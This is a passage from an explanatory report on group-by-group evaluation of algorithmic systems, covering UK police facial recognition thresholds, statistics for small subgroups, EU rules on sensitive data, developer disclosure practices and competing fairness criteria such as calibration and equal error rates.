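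Other public bodies were also slow to hear about the bias. In a parliamentary answer reproduced in Parallel Parliament's *Police*, the government says that ministers first learned of it in October 2024 and that the laboratory delivered its final report in April 2025. The Information Commissioner's Office, the data protection regulator, complains in its *Statement on the National Physical Laboratory facial recognition technology report* (2025) that nobody told it about the bias until the week before publication, despite its regular contact with the Home Office and police.

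### The police case

Police and the Home Office have a serious argument for a low threshold. A search produces a lead, which a trained operator and then an investigating officer must check and support with other evidence. If those checks work, a false match takes a few minutes to rule out, while a missed match may leave a rapist unidentified. Police also use the tool to identify missing people and the dead. The Home Office traces the database to the 2002 murder of two schoolgirls in Soham, which led to an inquiry that called for a national system for sharing police intelligence. As of November 2025, forces had not reported any wrongful arrests from these searches, although nobody knows how many people police had questioned after a false match.

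Public support for police use of face recognition does not settle where the threshold should be, because most people can benefit from a tool whose errors fall mainly on a minority. A briefing by POST, Parliament's science and technology office, cites Home Office research from 2025 in which 64% of the public supported this use and 11% opposed it.

The human check is the weak point. The software selects the closest faces from millions of photographs, so even its false candidates will tend to look convincing, and an officer has a reason to hope that one of them is right. In response to the laboratory's findings, police reissued their training and guidance, and the Home Office asked the police inspectorate, HMICFRS, to examine how forces used the results.

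Bot Mutiny's *UK Police Inspectors Warn Retrospective Facial Recognition Risks Wrongful Arrests* (2026) relays the Guardian's account of the inspectorate's November 2026 findings. Some investigators did not know that a result was "intelligence rather than evidence", and some acted on possible matches without making enough further enquiries. In a small number of cases, officers relied so heavily on a result that they took "inappropriate investigative action". Users also submitted blurred pictures or pictures with several faces, and forces had kept custody photographs that they should have deleted, which left the people in them still at risk of a false match.

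These findings show that human review does not always catch the algorithm's errors, but not that such mistakes were common. The inspectors also recognised the technology's potential. The government had asked the inspectorate to examine whether the bias had affected anyone, but missing records make that hard to establish. CaraComp lists poor record-keeping among the inspectorate's findings, and someone may become a suspect without any record of the search that led to them. CaraComp also reports that the inspectorate counted 291,341 searches in the year to March 2026, and that 74% of them returned at least one possible match. The figure was 14% under the stricter threshold in 2024, though the mix of photographs may also have changed.

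### The replacement algorithm

The Home Office has bought a new algorithm from Idemia. The National Physical Laboratory tested it on the same 401 people in *Accuracy and Equitability Evaluation of Idemia Facial Recognition Algorithm* (2025). Idemia uses a different scale for its scores. Every true match scored at least 3,981, and no false candidate scored more than 3,051. Any threshold between the two, such as 3,500, therefore gave perfect results for every group.

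The new algorithm's errors were also spread more evenly across groups when the laboratory deliberately set the threshold too low. At a setting where its overall false positive rate was 2%, the rate was 3.8% for Black women and 1.1% for White women. The old algorithm, at a threshold of 0.80, had a similar overall rate of 2.7%, but its rate was 9.9% for Black women and 0.1% for White women. At a very high threshold, the new algorithm correctly identified 90.2% of Black women and 95.3% of Black men.

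The Home Office's *Stronger laws for police using facial recognition technology* (2026) calls the new algorithm "proven to be highly accurate and without bias", which is a stronger claim than the evidence supports. The laboratory found no variation between groups within a range of thresholds, using mostly good photographs and a database of about 180,000. A database a hundred times larger would contain closer lookalikes, which would raise the highest scores for false matches, and blurred security-camera pictures would lower the scores for true matches. If the two ranges of scores overlap in practice, police will again have to choose which error to accept, although the differences between groups will probably be smaller than before.

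The Home Office had expected to start using the new algorithm in 2026, but it now says forces can introduce it from 2027. Forces still use the old one, and they could raise its threshold at any time.

### The planned law

On 4 November 2026, the government announced that it would write specific rules for police face recognition into law. Police technologies would need rigorous, independent testing for bias by age, gender and race. A new watchdog could seek a court injunction against a force that broke the rules, and a statutory code of practice would set standards for all forces. The Home Office's *New legal framework for law enforcement use of biometrics* (2026) adds that the watchdog would take over and expand the work of existing oversight bodies.

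Compulsory testing would not by itself have prevented the reversal in 2024, because the police chiefs already had the test results. The code would also need to cover who may change a threshold, what evidence they need and whether they must publish the threshold. Researchers could use a published threshold to look up the error rates for each group. Publishing it would give criminals little help, though police may worry about this, because a suspect on a security camera can do little with the knowledge that the threshold is 0.80 and not 0.85.

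## How to report results group by group

A disaggregated evaluation measures how well a system works for each of several groups of people and reports the results separately, as the National Physical Laboratory did in its test of police face recognition. The arithmetic is simple, but *Designing Disaggregated Evaluations of AI Systems* (Barocas, Guo and colleagues, 2021) describes a long series of choices that affect both the results and the people whose data evaluators use. Seven of the eight researchers who wrote it worked at Microsoft, one of the companies whose face software did badly on darker-skinned women in *Gender Shades*.

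### Planning the evaluation

Developers know their systems, can test them before release and can examine each component. Outsiders are more credible and may look for gaps that the developer has overlooked, but they can usually only feed a system inputs and record the outputs. If a bank doesn't show anyone its software's credit scores, outsiders cannot test the software at all.

Evaluators also have to choose between a confirmatory and an exploratory evaluation. In a confirmatory evaluation, they state a hypothesis in advance and account for everything else that could affect the result, such as the lighting in a face recognition test. In an exploratory evaluation, they look for possible gaps, which someone can then check more strictly. Barocas and colleagues class most well-known evaluations as exploratory, because confirmatory ones are hard to design.

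Testing only part of a system can hide a gap between groups. Before software can identify a face, another program has to detect the face in the picture. Suppose the detector finds 99% of light-skinned faces and 90% of dark-skinned ones, and the identification software gets 95% of the detected faces right in both groups. Testing the identification software alone would show no gap, but the whole system identifies about 94% of light-skinned people and 85.5% of dark-skinned people.

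The test data can come from four kinds of source, each with its own drawbacks:

| Source | Main advantage | Main problem |
|---|---|---|
| An existing dataset | Quick and cheap | Often has too few people from small groups |
| Data from the web | Evaluators can pick sites that show the groups they need | The people have rarely agreed to take part |
| Records of the system in use | Reflect the real users and conditions | May not say who belongs to which group |
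| New volunteers | Evaluators can recruit enough people from each group and ask them about themselves | Slow and expensive |

*Gender Shades* used photographs from parliamentary websites because darker-skinned women made up only 7.4% of one existing face dataset and 4.4% of another. Recruiting volunteers avoids this underrepresentation, but it adds to the burden on people who are already disadvantaged and can exclude some of them. Barocas and colleagues cite a study in which many disabled people could not record and upload the video or speech samples that might have improved systems for people like them.

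The choice of metric depends on who suffers from each kind of error. If face recognition controls an office door, a report that gives only false matches omits the employees locked out by missed matches. Error rates are also easier to read than success rates, because few readers notice that a system with 98% success fails twice as many people as one with 99%. A gap between groups can look small or large depending on how the report expresses it. If the software fails to recognize 1% of women and 10% of non-binary people, the difference is only 9 percentage points, but non-binary people face ten times the risk. Publishing the rate for every group lets readers calculate both the difference and the ratio.

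Finally, evaluators decide how much of their data and code to share, and with whom. The news organisation ProPublica published the data and code behind its evaluation of COMPAS, software that predicts whether defendants will reoffend, and other researchers used them to question ProPublica's conclusions. *Gender Shades* limited access to its photographs to non-commercial research to prevent misuse, which also meant companies could not use them to check their own software. *Audit Cards* (Staufer, Yang and colleagues, 2025) recommends that every evaluation report say who the evaluators were, what they tested and how, what access and resources they had, how they protected the integrity of the process, and who reviewed the work.

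### How quickly groups become too small

A score from a sample of test items is an estimate of how the system would do on all such items. The usual 95% margin of error is

margin = 1.96 × √(p × (1 − p) / n)

where p is the share of correct answers and n is the number of items. At 90% accuracy, the margin is about 2 percentage points with 1,000 items, 6 with 100 and 11 with 30. Halving the margin takes four times as many items. With 30 items the formula gives a range of 79% to 101%, which is impossible, so statisticians use other formulas for small samples. One of them, the Wilson interval, gives about 74% to 97%.

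A gap between two groups is less certain than either group's score. Suppose a system gets 90% of 1,000 items right for group A and 84% of 100 items right for group B. The gap is 6 points, but its margin of error is a little over 7, so the system may be worse for group B, though these results aren't enough to show that it is.

Groups quickly become small when attributes are combined. *A structured regression approach for evaluating model performance across intersectional subgroups* (Herlihy, Truong and colleagues, 2024) uses a test set of 5,000 patients drawn from US hospital records. The set included 2,689 women, of whom 620 were over 80, and only six of the women over 80 were Hispanic. Of the 32 possible combinations of gender, age band and race or ethnicity, eight had fewer than ten patients and nearly half had fewer than 25. Evaluators often drop such groups or merge them into a category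 called "other", whose members may have nothing in common except belonging to a small group.

In a very small group, even extreme unfairness can be impossible to prove. *Size-adaptive Hypothesis Testing for Fairness* (Ferrara, Cozzi and colleagues, 2025) calculates this limit for yes-or-no decisions such as loans. If a lender rejects half of all applicants, a group of ten needs at least nine rejections before the difference is statistically significant. If the lender rejects 90% of applicants, a group needs at least 35 members for the difference to be significant, even if all of them were rejected. The paper uses a standard test for large groups and a Bayesian method for small ones. The Bayesian method starts by treating all rejection rates as equally plausible, updates that with the data and reports the range in which the difference probably lies.

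When a group is too small to show whether a difference exists, a report should say "too few people to tell" rather than "no significant difference". Herlihy and colleagues could not detect any difference between groups in how often a model overlooked patients who later returned to hospital. They concluded that their samples were too small, not that the model treated the groups equally.

### False alarms

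Testing many groups creates the opposite problem. When there is no real gap, a test at the usual 5% level still gives a false alarm one time in 20. If a system works equally well for all 32 groups and an evaluator tests each separately, the chance of at least one false alarm is about 81%, assuming the tests are independent. A common remedy, the Bonferroni correction, divides the 5% by the number of tests, so each group is tested at about the 0.16% level. But this makes real gaps even harder to detect in small groups. An evaluator can reduce this problem by naming a few important groups in advance, applying the correction to those tests, and treating any other apparent gap as a lead to check with new data.

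Correcting for the number of tests doesn't help if the evaluator compares each group with the wrong baseline. *LLM GerryMandering* (Rahul, Jalihal and colleagues, 2026) examines how evaluators identify intersectional bias, meaning bias against a combination of identities beyond the separate biases against each one. Evaluators commonly report such bias if a model treats the combination worse than either identity alone. Suppose a model rates women 3 points higher for anxiety than men, and Muslims 4 points higher for depression than Hindus. It rates a Muslim woman 3 points higher for anxiety and 4 points higher for depression than a Hindu man, a combined distance of √(3² + 4²), or 5 points. Because 5 is more than either 3 or 4, evaluators using this rule would report intersectional bias, although the two separate biases account for the whole distance.

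To see how often this happens, the researchers built 150 artificial datasets in which identities never interacted and tested 738 pairs of identities in each. The usual rule produced an average of 66.1 false alarms per dataset, compared with 0.09 for their method, which compares each pair with the sum of its separate effects. When they added real interactions to the data, their method found 84% of them, while an improved version of the usual rule found 32%. Their method was less reliable when answers were rounded to a questionnaire's scale, producing at least one false alarm in 20% of datasets. The other published methods they tried did so in at least 73%.

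Rahul and colleagues had 13 open models answer questionnaires about 10,000 invented Indian people. On average, their method found interactions in 3.0% of the pairs, compared with 7.1% for the usual rule. The difference matters for claims about intersectional bias, but much less to a Muslim woman, who faces both biases whether or not they interact. A report should give her group's actual result as well as any difference from the sum of the two biases.

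Repeated measurements of the same people can also produce false positives. Herlihy and colleagues reanalysed a matched set of 4,282 clips, from only 105 speakers, taken from the 2020 speech recognition study by Koenecke, Nam and colleagues. Treating every clip as independent suggested that race and gender interacted. When Herlihy and colleagues used one average per speaker, the margins of error grew substantially and the evidence for an interaction disappeared, but the differences by race and by gender remained.

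### Borrowing information from other groups

A group's own items are not the only evidence about it. If a system scores around 90% for most groups, a score of 76% for a group with 25 items is probably partly bad luck. Hierarchical models make use of this by treating the groups' true scores as varying around a common average. In a simple version, called empirical Bayes, the estimate for a group is

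estimate = m + τ² / (τ² + σ²) × (s − m)

where m is the average across groups, s is the group's own score, τ is how much true scores typically differ between groups, and σ is the standard error of the group's score. Suppose m is 90 and τ is 4. With 25 items, σ is about 6, so the fraction is 16/52 and the estimate is about 86. With 400 items, σ is about 1.5, and the same score of 76 gives an estimate of about 78. The fewer items a group has, the more the method relies on everyone else.

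Herlihy and colleagues developed a more flexible method, structured regression. It predicts a group's score from the group's attributes, so the estimate for Hispanic women over 80 draws on results for other Hispanic patients, other women and other people over 80. It can also use facts such as how often the group's members had been in hospital the year before. Each of the 32 groups also has its own term, which lets its score differ from what its attributes predict. A penalty keeps these terms small unless the data support larger ones. With no penalty, the method returns each group's raw score, and with a very large one, it gives every group the same score. The researchers set the penalty by testing how well the results predicted held-back data.

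They tested the method on a model that predicts which diabetes patients will return to hospital within 30 days. They treated the results on all of their nearly 74,000 hospital admissions as the truth, then checked how close each method came using samples of 5,000. Structured regression was much more accurate than raw scores, especially for groups of 25 or fewer, and its margins of error were up to 20% narrower and still reliable. A rival method had even narrower margins, but the true score fell outside them too often. Empirical Bayes was about as accurate as structured regression.

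Narrowing the margin of error by 20% is equivalent to adding about 56% more patients, so for the six Hispanic women over 80 it is like having nine. That helps, but it doesn't replace recruiting more of them. The method also has a drawback. If a system fails a small group but serves similar groups well, borrowing information from those groups will make the failure look milder. Publishing the raw score and the number of people beside the adjusted estimate lets readers see when this may have happened. *A statistical framework for identifying subgroup vulnerability to predictive multiplicity* (2026), a clinical study, uses such adjustment only as a secondary analysis.

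### Learning who belongs to which group

The evaluator must know who is in each group before doing any of these calculations. The insurer with the triage chatbot probably has its members' ages but not their ethnicity. It can ask members for their ethnicity, rely on a label someone else gave them, or guess.

Asking people their race and gender is usually best, because they can describe themselves. But some people skip the question, and they may differ from those who answer. If members who distrust the insurer leave the box empty and also tell its chatbot less about their symptoms, the score for their ethnic group will leave them out and look better than it should. HUMAINE could compare voters by age and ethnicity because it recruited them by group, whereas most websites have little information about their visitors.

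Labels from other people or institutions are easier to get. But an official document may record a sex that conflicts with a person's gender, and a paid worker who labels faces in photographs sees only how someone looks. Barocas and colleagues add that assigning labels to people without asking them is ethically questionable even when the labels are right.

Evaluators who have only a person's name and address can estimate ethnicity from how common the surname is in each ethnic group and which groups live in the neighbourhood. The estimate is wrong for many people who have taken a spouse's surname, were adopted or live where few others share their background.

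Such errors distort the scores of small groups the most. In the earlier example of system X, 900 messages came from group A, with a score of 95%, and 100 came from group B, with a score of 60%. Suppose software guesses each sender's group correctly 90% of the time. It labels 90 of group B's messages as B, but also 90 of group A's, so half the messages labelled B come from group A. The reported score for group B rises to 77.5%, and the gap between the groups shrinks from 35 points to 17. The distortion could be larger or smaller if the software mislabels people more often when the system serves them badly.

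Evaluators can avoid some of these difficulties by measuring a physical property instead of a social category. This makes sense when the property may cause the error, as melanin may cause errors in pulse oximeter readings. But race affects people's lives in ways beyond skin colour, so grouping results by skin tone cannot show how a hiring tool treats Black applicants with Black-sounding names.

### People who do not fit or do not want to be counted

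Many forms and datasets record only two genders. *Who Evaluates AI's Social Impacts?* (Reuel, Ghosh and colleagues, 2025) warns that bias tests built on such data erase non-binary people. Even with a third option, only a handful of people in a test with 1,000 users may choose it, too few for a reliable measurement. The insurer would have to recruit more non-binary people or say that it does not know how well its chatbot serves them.

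Other people fit the categories but object to being counted. A list of minority members compiled to check for bias can still endanger them if a hostile government or employer gets hold of it. Some people may also not want the system to become more accurate. Barocas and colleagues point out that some regard face recognition as a threat whether it works well or badly. For example, a protester who does not want cameras to identify her does not benefit from donating photographs that would improve their accuracy.

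Refusal also has a drawback, because if most members of a group decline to be counted, nobody can show that a system fails them. The case for counting people by group is strongest when they cannot avoid a system and want it to work, as with a hospital monitor, and weakest when they oppose its use on them. Barocas and colleagues leave open who should decide whether an evaluation takes place. At the least, an evaluator can make questions about group membership optional, report how many people declined and store the answers apart from names.

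### The EU's rule on sensitive data

European data protection law restricts the use of "special categories" of personal data, which include ethnic origin, religion, health and sexual orientation, but not age or gender. The restriction protects minorities from profiling, but it can also prevent a company from finding out whether its software discriminates against them. The AI Act originally made an exception for providers of high-risk systems, the companies that develop software for sensitive uses such as hiring. They have to look for and correct harmful bias, and under Article 10(5) they could process sensitive data to do so.

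The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) replaced that paragraph with a broader Article 4a. The change took effect on 27 July 2026, according to *Rewriting the rules of AI* from the IAPP, an association of privacy professionals. The exception now also covers deployers of high-risk systems (the organisations that use them), and both providers and deployers of other AI systems and models. According to the regulation's preamble, bias can arise from how an organisation uses a system, and lower-risk tools can also do harm, for example by wrongly keeping some groups from getting public permits.

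The processing must be strictly necessary, and six conditions apply:

- Other data, including synthetic or anonymous data, would not do the job.
- Technical limits prevent reuse, and the organisation applies up-to-date security, including replacing names with codes.
- Only authorised people have access, and the organisation documents it.
- No other party receives or sees the data.
- The organisation deletes the data once it has corrected the bias or the retention period ends, whichever comes first.
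- Its records explain why it needed sensitive data.

These conditions reduce the danger of a leaked list, but they make results harder to check. Read literally, the fourth stops a company from giving the labelled data to an independent auditor. Under the fifth, a company that corrects a gap and later updates its model may have to collect the data again to see whether the gap has returned. Article 4a does not cover academics and journalists who are neither providers nor deployers, so they need another legal basis, such as the explicit consent of volunteers.

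Privacy advocates and regulators had worried that the exception would become too wide. The National Law Review reports that in January 2026 the EU's data protection authorities asked for a strict necessity test and a clearly limited scope. The final text includes the strict test and, for the newly covered organisations, limits the exception to biases likely to affect health, safety or fundamental rights or to cause illegal discrimination. EDRi, a network of digital rights groups, still says in its *AI Omnibus analysis* (2026) that the regulation weakens or complicates the safeguards on sensitive data. A separate bill may change the wider rules on personal data. Rudl (2026), in *Mehr KI-Training, weniger Datenschutz*, reports that member states agreed their position on that bill in October 2026.

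Article 4a permits the newly covered organisations to look for bias but explicitly does not oblige them to. A company that offers a general chatbot can therefore lawfully choose whether to test how well the chatbot serves different ethnic groups.

### How often developers report group results

Developers are expected to publish such results largely because of model cards, short documents that Margaret Mitchell and colleagues proposed in 2019. A model card describes what a model is for, how its makers tested it and where it should not be used. The template, reproduced in *Bias is a Math Problem, AI Bias is a Technical Problem* (2025), has a section for results by single factors, such as gender, and by combinations of them. Many developers now publish something called a model card or system card, but they don't have to fill in that section. *Position* (2026), a paper on fairness tests for generative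 models, describes the format's coverage of fairness as "encouraged but general". It proposes a separate "fairness card" that would also report how often a model refuses requests and how much results vary between runs.

Reuel and colleagues conducted the most detailed audit of what developers publish. They examined the reports that accompanied 186 model releases up to the third quarter of 2025 and scored each on seven topics, including whether the model performs differently for different groups. A report scored 0 if it did not mention the topic, 1 for a vague mention, 2 for concrete results and 3 for results with enough detail to interpret them.

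The 47 releases from 2025 averaged about 0.7 for reporting differences between groups. Reuel and colleagues do not state in their main text how many gave actual results, but the quarterly averages imply that at most 15 could have done so, and only if every report that mentioned the topic scored exactly 2. Over the whole period, Cohere averaged 2.0, Google 1.33, OpenAI 1.18, Meta 0.75, Anthropic 0.67 and DeepSeek 0.6. Four of the 16 developers in the published comparison, including the Allen Institute for AI and Z.ai, scored zero. These scores measure how much a developer disclosed, not how fair its models were, and they do not cover models from 2026.

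Reporting on bias and stereotypes has declined over the years, while reporting on differences in performance has stayed low, averaging about 0.6 in 2023 and 0.7 in 2024 and 2025.

Companies have also become less open in general. Developers averaged 40 points out of 100 in *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025), down from 58 the year before. Part of the fall may come from changes to the index, since Stanford CRFM made several criteria stricter and scored four of the 13 companies for the first time (*The Foundation Model Transparency Index*, 2025).

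Independent researchers fill some of the gap. Across all seven topics, third-party evaluations averaged 2.64 for detail, compared with 0.77 for developers' own reports. The comparison favors third parties because Reuel and colleagues searched for studies of these topics, which left out researchers who ignored them. Third parties also concentrate on popular American and Chinese models, so people who use a less well-known model may find no published results for their group, either from its developer or from anyone else.

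Reuel and colleagues also interviewed ten people from organisations that develop models. One, from a company, said of bias that "it's something we downplay" in the current political climate. The same person said evaluations are often run only if they help sell the product or affect business results, or "if regulation forces us". Another said companies worry more about toxic output, which can embarrass them, than about unequal performance. Reuel and colleagues suggest standard templates and legal protection for developers who report problems in good faith, but warn that new reporting duties could burden small developers and organisations in poorer countries most.

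## What a gap between groups does and does not show

A report that gives every group's score can still mislead readers. A system may score lower for one group even when it serves that group as well as it could, and equal scores don't guarantee that it is fair.

Suppose software predicts which patients will return to hospital within a month. In group A, half the patients have a 10% chance of returning and half have a 90% chance. In group B, half have a 40% chance and half have a 60% chance. The software calculates each patient's risk exactly and flags everyone whose risk is above 50%.

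| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Patients who return | 50% | 50% |
| Correct predictions | 90% | 60% |
| False positive rate | 10% | 40% |

Nobody could predict better from the same information. Group B's patients are harder to predict, as a fair coin is harder to predict than a loaded one. In *The Measure and Mismeasure of Fairness*, Corbett-Davies and Goel (2018) discuss this as infra-marginality, arguing that when the spread of risk differs between groups, accurate risk estimates normally produce unequal error rates. Without new information, developers could equalise accuracy here only by making it worse for group A, for example by reversing 37.5% of that group's predictions at random.

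A 60% risk is only the best estimate from what the hospital has recorded. If group B's members see doctors less often and have less complete records, fuller records might divide them into patients with a 10% risk and patients with a 90% risk, as in group A. The gap would then come from poor records, which the hospital could improve. The philosopher Grant calls a similar problem "evidentiary unfairness", according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Algorithmic Fairness*. People in a poor neighbourhood who would repay a loan may struggle to show it, because the available evidence doesn't distinguish them from their neighbours.

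Real evaluations can be just as hard to interpret. In *Detection and Validation of Hidden Subgroup Disparities in Clinical AI* (2026), accuracy ranged from 61% to 92% across groups of patients that an algorithm had picked out. But the share of patients with the condition also ranged from 8% to 61%, which may account for part of the difference. A program that declares everyone healthy is right 92% of the time in a group where 8% are ill, but only 39% of the time where 61% are ill. Accuracy was also 3 points below average for Black patients, which concealed a mixed result. The software detected more of those who were ill, by 13 points, but raised more false alarms.

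### Calibration, predictive parity and equal error rates

Much of the debate about unequal scores began with COMPAS, the software that predicts whether defendants will reoffend. ProPublica reported that Black defendants who did not reoffend were almost twice as likely as white ones to have a high-risk rating. Northpointe, the company behind COMPAS, replied that a high-risk rating was about equally reliable for both groups. Both were right about the numbers, but they were using different criteria of fairness. Chouldechova (2017), in *Fair prediction with disparate impact*, defines the main ones:

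- Calibration: among people with the same score, the same share go on to reoffend in every group.
- Predictive parity: among people the software flags as high risk, the same share go on to reoffend in every group. This share is the software's precision.
- Equal error rates: people who do not reoffend have the same chance of a false positive in every group, and people who do reoffend have the same chance of a missed detection.

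Software generally cannot meet the last two criteria together when groups have different base rates, meaning that reoffending is more common in one group than in another. The reason is simple arithmetic. Take a group of N people with a base rate of p. The software correctly flags p × N × sensitivity of them, where sensitivity is the share of actual reoffenders it flags. For each correct flag there are (1 − precision) / precision false ones. Dividing the false flags by the (1 − p) × N people who do not reoffend gives Chouldechova's formula:

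false positive rate = p / (1 − p) × (1 − precision) / precision × sensitivity

Suppose precision and sensitivity are both 0.8 in two groups of 1,000 people:

| | Group C | Group D |
|---|---|---|
| Base rate | 50% | 20% |
| People who reoffend | 500 | 200 |
| Correct flags | 400 | 160 |
| False flags | 100 | 40 |
| People who do not reoffend | 500 | 800 |
| False positive rate | 20% | 5% |

The software flags four-fifths of reoffenders in each group, and four-fifths of its flags are right in each group. But people who would not reoffend are four times as likely to be flagged in group C as in group D. *Fairness Metrics* (2020) points out that when base rates differ, sensitivity and precision can both be equal across groups only if false positive rates differ. All three can be equal only if the base rates are equal or the predictions are perfect.

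Developers can choose which criterion to give up, but the software may then make many more errors. To lower group C's false positive rate to 5% and keep its precision at 80%, they would have to let the group's sensitivity fall to 20%, so the software would miss 400 of the 500 reoffenders instead of 100. They could instead keep sensitivity at 80% and let group D's false positive rate rise to 20%, but half of that group's flags would then be wrong. Chouldechova thinks that letting precision differ between groups may be best in some cases, and notes that developers can do this by using a different threshold for each group.

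In the COMPAS data, which cover 6,150 defendants in Broward County, Florida, the recorded reoffending rate was 51% for Black defendants and 39% for white defendants. If precision and sensitivity were equal for both groups, these base rates would make the false positive rate about 1.6 times as high for Black defendants. They therefore account for much, but not all, of the almost twofold gap ProPublica reported. COMPAS also flagged a larger share of Black reoffenders than of white ones, which raises the false positive rate at a given base rate and precision. Lowering the false positive rate for Black defendants to the rate for white defendants, at equal precision, would have meant missing about 70% of Black reoffenders.

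The gap can still do harm, and how much depends on how the score is used. Suppose a judge sentences everyone with a high-risk rating to 12 months in prison and everyone else to 2 months. People who would not have reoffended then serve an average of 4 months in group C and 2.5 months in group D. If a high-risk rating led to job training instead of prison, a false positive might be welcome.

Philosophers disagree about which criterion fairness requires. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Hedden considers calibration within each group the only necessary criterion, because without it the same score would mean different things for different groups. Hellman focuses on the balance between false positives and missed cases. If that balance differs between groups, the designers may have worried less about jailing innocent people from one of them. But different base rates can also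 cause the difference, so Hellman treats it as a sign of possible unfairness, not proof.

Calibration alone is a weak guarantee, as Corbett-Davies and Goel show with redlining, the illegal practice of refusing loans to people in minority neighbourhoods. Suppose half the applicants in a neighbourhood have a 5% risk of default and the other half have a 35% risk. A bank that looks only at addresses estimates everyone's risk at 20%, and if its limit is 15%, it refuses them all. Its scores are calibrated if Black and white applicants from the same neighbourhood default at similar rates. Yet the bank refuses the applicants with a 5% risk, whom it could identify by checking income and credit history.

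### Why the groups differ

The likely cause of a gap depends on how the groups differ. Pfohl, Harris and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding challenges to the interpretation of disaggregated evaluations of algorithmic fairness*, worked out what results an ideal model would produce under several kinds of difference. An ideal model here is one that gives the best possible risk estimate from the information it has. The researchers, most of whom work at Google, assume that accurate prediction for every group is the right goal. They consider four basic situations:

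- Covariate shift: the groups have different characteristics, but people with the same characteristics have the same risk. One group may be older, for example, while 70-year-olds have the same risk in both.
- Outcome shift: the groups have the same mix of recorded characteristics, but those characteristics go with different risks. Perhaps one group works with a dangerous chemical that its medical records do not mention.
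- Label shift: a disease is more common in one group, but it looks the same in everyone who has it.
- Presentation shift: the disease is equally common in both groups but causes different symptoms.

None of these situations guarantees equal accuracy, even for an ideal model with unlimited, representative data. What an ideal model does guarantee depends partly on whether it knows who belongs to which group:

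| Situation | Model does not know the group | Model knows the group |
|---|---|---|
| Covariate shift | Calibration | Calibration |
| Outcome shift | Neither | Calibration |
| Label shift | Equal error rates | Calibration |
| Presentation shift | Neither | Calibration |

Calibration in this table means that a given score corresponds to the same risk in every group. Under label shift, calibration conflicts with equal error rates, as in Chouldechova's formula. A model that ignores group membership has equal error rates, but a given score corresponds to different risks in different groups. Adding group membership as an input calibrates the scores but makes the error rates unequal.

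Leaving group membership out of a risk score can be unfair. Corbett-Davies and Goel found that women with a COMPAS score of seven reoffended less than 50% of the time, compared with more than 60% for men with the same score. Women with a seven were about as risky as men with a five. Judges who relied on the score would detain some women while releasing riskier men. Wisconsin uses separate tools for women and men to avoid this.

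Selection bias is harder to deal with because it can hide a problem from everyone who uses the data. Suppose a hospital invites 1,000 people from each of two groups to a check-up, and 200 people in each group are ill. Everyone in the first group comes, but half the ill people in the second cannot. The records for the second group will include 100 ill people among 900, or 11%, when the true rate is 20%. A model trained on these records will estimate that group's risk at about half its real level, and evaluators who test it on the same records will find it well calibrated.

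Whether selection bias ruins an evaluation depends on its cause. Pfohl and colleagues show that if attendance depends only on group membership or on characteristics the model uses, an ideal model that takes group membership as an input stays calibrated for the whole population. If attendance also depends on the outcome, as in the check-up example, the model may not stay calibrated. Evaluators cannot detect this problem from the records alone, so they have to find out who is missing and why.

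### Comparing like with like

Pfohl and colleagues propose a further check for evaluators who suspect that a gap comes from differences in age, income or some other characteristic. The evaluators reweight the whole population to resemble the group in that characteristic, then compare the reweighted population's score with the group's actual score.

Suppose 40% of all patients are old, but 80% of patients in group E are. A system is right for 95% of young patients and 80% of old ones, so it scores 89% overall. If those rates also hold within group E, the group's score is 83%. An evaluator can match the group's age mix by giving each old patient in the full population a weight of 2 and each young patient a weight of 1/3. The reweighted population also scores 83%, so age accounts for the whole 6-point gap. If group E had scored 78%, age would account for 6 points of an 11-point gap and leave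 5 unexplained.

An explained gap may still be the developers' fault. A system might do badly on old patients because its developers collected too little data about them, but the weighted comparison would attribute the gap to age. Pfohl and colleagues warn that even a very poor model can pass this check under covariate shift. The check also becomes uninformative when almost nobody in one group resembles anyone in the other, because the reweighted population then consists mostly of the group it is being compared with, so little or no gap can appear.

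Choosing what to adjust for is partly a moral decision. If a lender refuses more Black applicants and the difference disappears after adjusting for income, the lender may say that race played no part. Hu and Kohler-Hausmann, whose argument is also covered in the Stanford Encyclopedia, question whether anyone can separate race or sex so cleanly from the traits that go with it. In their example, society steers men towards mathematics and women away from it, so software that favours mathematics graduates is not blind to sex. Publishing both the raw gap and the adjusted one lets readers judge whether the adjustment was reasonable.

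Pfohl and colleagues tried the method on California census data with two prediction tasks. One was whether a working adult earned more than $50,000, as 50% of white people and 20% of Hispanic people in the data did. The other was whether someone on a low income had public health insurance. For income, adding race and ethnicity to the model's inputs improved its predictions only a little, and other characteristics explained much of the difference in performance between groups. For insurance, adding them improved predictions for nearly every group, and other characteristics generally did not explain the differences. The two gaps therefore called for different responses, even though the data came from the same survey.

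The same score from the income model also corresponded to a different chance of a high income for the "Other" group than for everyone else. This group combined American Indians, Alaska Natives, Native Hawaiians and Pacific Islanders, and made up 8,910 of about 950,000 people. Adding race and ethnicity to the model did not fix the mismatch, but training a separate model for the group did. Pfohl and colleagues suggest that the group's small share of the data may have been the cause.

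### When the right answer is biased

All these methods compare predictions with a recorded outcome. If that outcome is a poor record of what matters, a system can look equal across groups by these methods and still treat the groups very unequally.

The best-documented case is the US health care software that chose patients for extra support, using cost as a stand-in for need. *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm* (Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues, 2019) uses the software's scores for 6,079 Black and 43,539 white patients at one large hospital, along with their medical records and later costs. The software did not use race. Patients in the top 3% of scores qualified for the support automatically, and doctors considered the rest of the top 45%.

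The software looked fair when judged by cost but not when judged by health. Black and white patients with the same score had roughly the same costs the following year, for example $5,147 and $4,995 at the median score. But at the cut-off for automatic enrolment, Black patients had an average of 4.8 active chronic conditions, 26.3% more than white patients' average of 3.8. Black patients also had more severe diabetes, high blood pressure, anaemia and kidney disease than white patients with the same scores.

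The two results are compatible because Black patients' care cost an average of $1,801 a year less than that of equally ill white patients. Everyone in the study had insurance, but Obermeyer and colleagues point to other barriers to care, such as transport, work and childcare, and to distrust of doctors and discrimination by them. More accurate cost predictions would not have helped, because Black patients' care really did cost less.

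To measure the effect, the researchers simulated replacing healthier white patients just above the cut-off with sicker Black patients just below it, until the two groups were equally ill at the margin. Among patients who qualified automatically, the share who were Black rose from 17.7% to 46.5%.

They then trained three new models in the same way, changing only the target. The table shows whom each model placed in the top 3%, and how much of all patients' costs and illness those people accounted for:

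| Target | Black patients in the top 3% | Share of all costs | Share of all active chronic conditions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Total cost | 14.1% | 16.5% | 10.5% |
| Avoidable cost (emergencies and hospital stays) | 21.0% | 14.2% | 13.0% |
| Active chronic conditions | 26.7% | 12.1% | 14.8% |

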